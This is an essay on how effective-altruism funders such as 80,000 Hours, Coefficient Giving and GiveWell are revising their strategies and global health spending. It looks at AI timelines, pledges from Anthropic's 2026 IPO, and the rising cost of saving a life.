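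untanglerfish, a forum commenter, proposed a public commitment to return to a broad focus if investment in AI fell below a set amount, or if models failed a chosen test by 2030. The charity had said it would look for signs that its plan was failing, but that its threshold for changing course would be fairly high. Its timelines soon moved in the direction untanglerfish had in mind. Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the version of the announcement on its own site, referred to AGI by 2030. The charity then changed this to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI was likelier to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gave neither period a probability above 50 percent.

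80,000 Hours has kept its focus on AI. In its latest strategy, it still calls itself cause-neutral and says its work would change if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem, but it names no test or date (80,000 Hours, 2026). Keeping the focus is defensible, since the charity put AI first even when it expected AGI much later. But it gave shorter timelines as a reason for dropping other causes, so it should be able to say roughly how much longer timelines would have to become before it took those causes up again.

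### Billions more for global health

Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its funding for a cause it already supported. In December 2025 it committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In July it raised that to $1 billion, which would nearly double everything it had committed to them over the previous decade. On 30 November it added $1.5 billion for GiveWell's main grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028, a total of $3.5 billion. The money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

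Coefficient Giving increased its allocation mainly because it expected more money for global health later, from Good Ventures and others, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Charities would need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they could use that money.

Larger donations in the future are a reason to spend more now, because each additional billion given in a year saves fewer lives. Suppose that each year the first $1 billion for global health saves lives at $5,000 each, the second at $10,000 and the third at $15,000. If donors plan to give $1 billion this year and $3 billion next year, moving $1 billion from next year to this year would save 100,000 lives with that money instead of about 67,000.

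The July announcement lists transformative AI as "a secondary factor". Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for global health donations. A higher probability of transformative AI, or an earlier arrival, is therefore a reason to spend a fixed sum sooner. Alexander Berger and his colleague Otis Reid have different timelines, but the argument supports earlier spending under both. A third factor was that Good Ventures had long wanted to give faster.

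Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, described the reasoning in November as largely the same. The explanation for the faster giving again included future donors and the time charities need to grow. Reid attributed the increase primarily to Tuna and Moskovitz's wish to give sooner, and did not repeat the point about transformative AI.

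Funders have reason to spend soon if they expect donors to have more money later or the world to need less of it, but the two forecasts support different grants. A funder who expects donations to rise sharply should pay charities to train managers and open offices, so that they can use the money when it comes. For a funder who expects poverty to end within ten years, bed nets this year look better than a regional office that won't be fully staffed until 2031.

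The malaria money will begin with a partnership with the Global Fund that will both pay for programmes in the countries where malaria kills the most children and build channels for later donors to use. Reid explains the choice by malaria's death toll of about 610,000 in 2024, the cheap and well-tested tools against it, and the lack of recent progress. Malaria nets suit short timelines very well, but a funder who had never heard of AGI could have chosen them for the same reasons, so the choice is weak evidence of how seriously anyone took the forecast.

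Large commitments also take time to spend. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants in 2026, worth about $373 million, out of the $1 billion it had committed for the year. One of these grants, for $62.6 million, pays for more than 16 million mosquito nets in Nigeria.

### The AI fortunes

Much of the money that funders expect would come from shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion, and ended the day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Most of the money raised in the sale went to the company, but charities hope to benefit from shares that other people and a new company fund still hold.

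The seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, as Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays estimates by the news site TechCrunch for the other sources:

| Source | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion |
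| Employees' pledges | $23 billion |
| Anthropic's contribution to match employees' gifts | $53 billion |

These come to about $268 billion, though the estimates use slightly different share prices. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger put the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors together at perhaps $400 billion in July. If they spent a tenth of that each year, it would be $40 billion, roughly five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The Center for Global Development compares sums of this size with the US government's foreign aid, which was about $50 billion in 2025, down from an average of about $75 billion in the previous three years.

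Nobody knows how much of this will reach the poor. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, stresses that the founders can withdraw their pledge and that its value depends on the share price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic's own fund is for research and activities that increase AI's benefits to humanity, which need not include aid to the poor such as bed nets. Its first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

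The value of the founders' pledge depends on Anthropic's share price. The pledge was worth about $38 billion in February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, according to an estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* By November it was worth three times as much, although no one had promised a larger share, and its value could also fall.

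Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the future money as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that owners soon give away, and the share of those gifts that goes to its global health and wellbeing causes. If the assets are worth $400 billion, the owners give away 10 percent a year, and a tenth of that goes to these causes, the total is $4 billion a year. But Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who took part in the conversation with Berger, noted that the rich have tended to give only 1 to 1.5 percent a year. If the assets lose half their value and the owners give 1.5 percent, the same one-tenth share comes to $300 million a year, less than GiveWell committed in 2025.

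Reich also saw a reason the owners might give faster than usual. People at AI companies often say that AGI will bring material abundance within a decade or two. If they believe this, they should expect fewer causes to need their money afterwards, so they should give it away before then. A forecast of donations therefore depends partly on what the donors expect AI to do.

### What happens to the cost of saving a life

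Berger has suggested that the cost of saving a life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. Donors who look for the best value fund the cheapest opportunities first, so each further billion still saves children, but fewer than the billion before it.

GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have already lowered the cost-effectiveness they require of grants. In 2026, GiveWell lowered its minimum from eight times its benchmark to six. Coefficient Giving halved its requirement, from saving a year of healthy life for about $50 to saving one for about $100, which it thinks is roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. If a grant at eight times the benchmark saved a life for $5,000, saving a life would cost about $6,700 at six times the benchmark, $8,900 at 4.5 times, and $15,000 at 2.7 times.

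The prospect of donations from owners of AI shares already affects causes that have nothing to do with AI. If those owners are about to pay for the cheapest nets and vaccines, a teacher who gives $1,000 a year to fight malaria will do less good with the next donation than with this year's, even if the teacher doubts that AGI is coming. The same could happen to donations for hen welfare campaigns and AI safety. It would only require investors to keep thinking that AI companies will make enormous profits, even if AI never cures a disease or replaces a worker in Malawi.

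AI shares may also be worth least when each dollar would do the most good, which would be a reason for a donor to give early or hold something else. Suppose a donor holds $1,000 of AI shares and saving a life costs $5,000 today. There is an even chance that AI does well, in which case the shares double but other donors push the cost of saving a life up to $15,000. Otherwise, the shares lose 80 percent of their value and the cost stays at $5,000. If the donor waits, the shares will be worth $1,100 on average but will save only about 0.09 lives on average, compared with 0.2 if the donor sells them and gives today.

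### Preparing for the money more than for the world

In August 2026, three months before Anthropic's listing, Conrad argued that grantmakers outside catastrophic risk were preparing well for the new money but badly for a changed world. Some had begun spending more to make the later increase less abrupt. Others were trying to start projects that could grow very large, though they might have as little as nine months to do it. Conrad expected most of the new money to go to AI safety, but thought the rest could double funding for animal welfare or global health.

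Conrad, a grantmaker, suspected that colleagues find the prospect of riches more exciting to discuss, and that those outside AI would rather not believe things could become "completely crazy and scary". Conrad wrote the post quickly and gave about a 70 percent chance that some version of its main claim is true.

Coefficient Giving's behaviour fits the description fairly well. Its request for projects in a world with transformative AI is tiny beside its commitments to GiveWell's recommendations, though research is also much cheaper than nets. Better evidence comes from Launchpad Funds, a programme it announced in September to create or expand funds for particular problems in global health and wellbeing. It will favour those that could absorb $100 million or more from other donors over the next several years. The announcement does not mention whether the problem would look the same after transformative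 AI.

The dismantling of the US aid agency, which Conrad used as a precedent, shows what this kind of preparation misses. A charity could have doubled its staff in 2024 expecting large new gifts and still had no plan for losing American support a year later. An animal charity might raise enough from AI donors to open ten new offices, only for cheaper cultivated meat to make a legal ban its most urgent problem.

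Conrad wanted grantmakers to favour projects that would hold up under fairly short AI timelines, and to look outside their existing strategies for projects that could make sudden progress if science sped up. Conrad also recommended reading enough about AI to notice a turning point, because there might be a moment like March 2020, when the pandemic made it obvious that ordinary plans had to stop. Everyone in EA would then need to help with AI policy, and grantmakers who already knew the subject and had friends in AI safety would have less to learn.

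The forum user emillindberg thought the best part of the argument was that it did not depend on predicting AGI correctly, because some projects would be valuable either way. The difficulty was avoiding both complacency and overreaction. Another reader wanted forecasts of how much money would arrive and when, which would help a charity decide whether to hire fifty people next spring or wait a year.

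In a harsher reply, a commenter argued that grantmakers who stay outside AI because they would be bad at AI grants might still do some other job that helps with AI. Their present work might even be harmful, the commenter added, if it drew donors away from AI safety. That could happen with a donor choosing between AI safety and the grantmaker's cause, but it is much less of a worry with donors who care only about malaria or hens. If Conrad is right that most of the new money will go to AI safety, an extra dollar there will also do less good than it once did.

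### What the others have said

GiveWell's two main goals for 2026 are to expand its research quickly so that it can direct much more money, and to fund as many of the best opportunities as it can. Neither goal concerns a world transformed by AI. The discount rate GiveWell set in 2020 included 1.4 percentage points a year for upheavals of every kind, and GiveWell does not appear to have announced any increase because of AI.

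Coefficient Giving, GiveWell's biggest funder, cites transformative AI as a reason to spend its global health money sooner. But it chooses many of the grants using estimates in which GiveWell seems to treat a change in the structure of the economy as a remote possibility. If the forecast affects when to give, it should also affect how much weight a child's wages in 2050 get when comparing deworming with bed nets. GiveWell could address this by publishing its estimates under several AI timelines, so that each funder could use the one closest to its own forecast.

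Rethink Priorities has gone further in one respect, by showing donors a figure they can dispute. Under some worldviews, its fund applies a 40 percent cut to work outside AI, though the cut is crude.

Founders Pledge and Ambitious Impact, an organisation that helps people start new charities, do not appear to have published any policy on how AI timelines affect their choices in global health or animal welfare. The main funds that support animal charities do not appear to have published one either, although Conrad had seen signs, some private, that people were beginning to look for the projects he had in mind. Staff may well discuss timelines without publishing anything, so the lack of a published policy is weak evidence that they ignore timelines.

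The question matters especially to people who start charities, because a new charity may need years to find staff, test its programme and win a government's trust. If the median wait for a transition is five years, a charity that needs five years to become effective loses half its value to the delay, as a corporate pledge on hens does. An idea that could help people within a year might then be a better choice than a slower one that looks 50 percent better before counting the delay.
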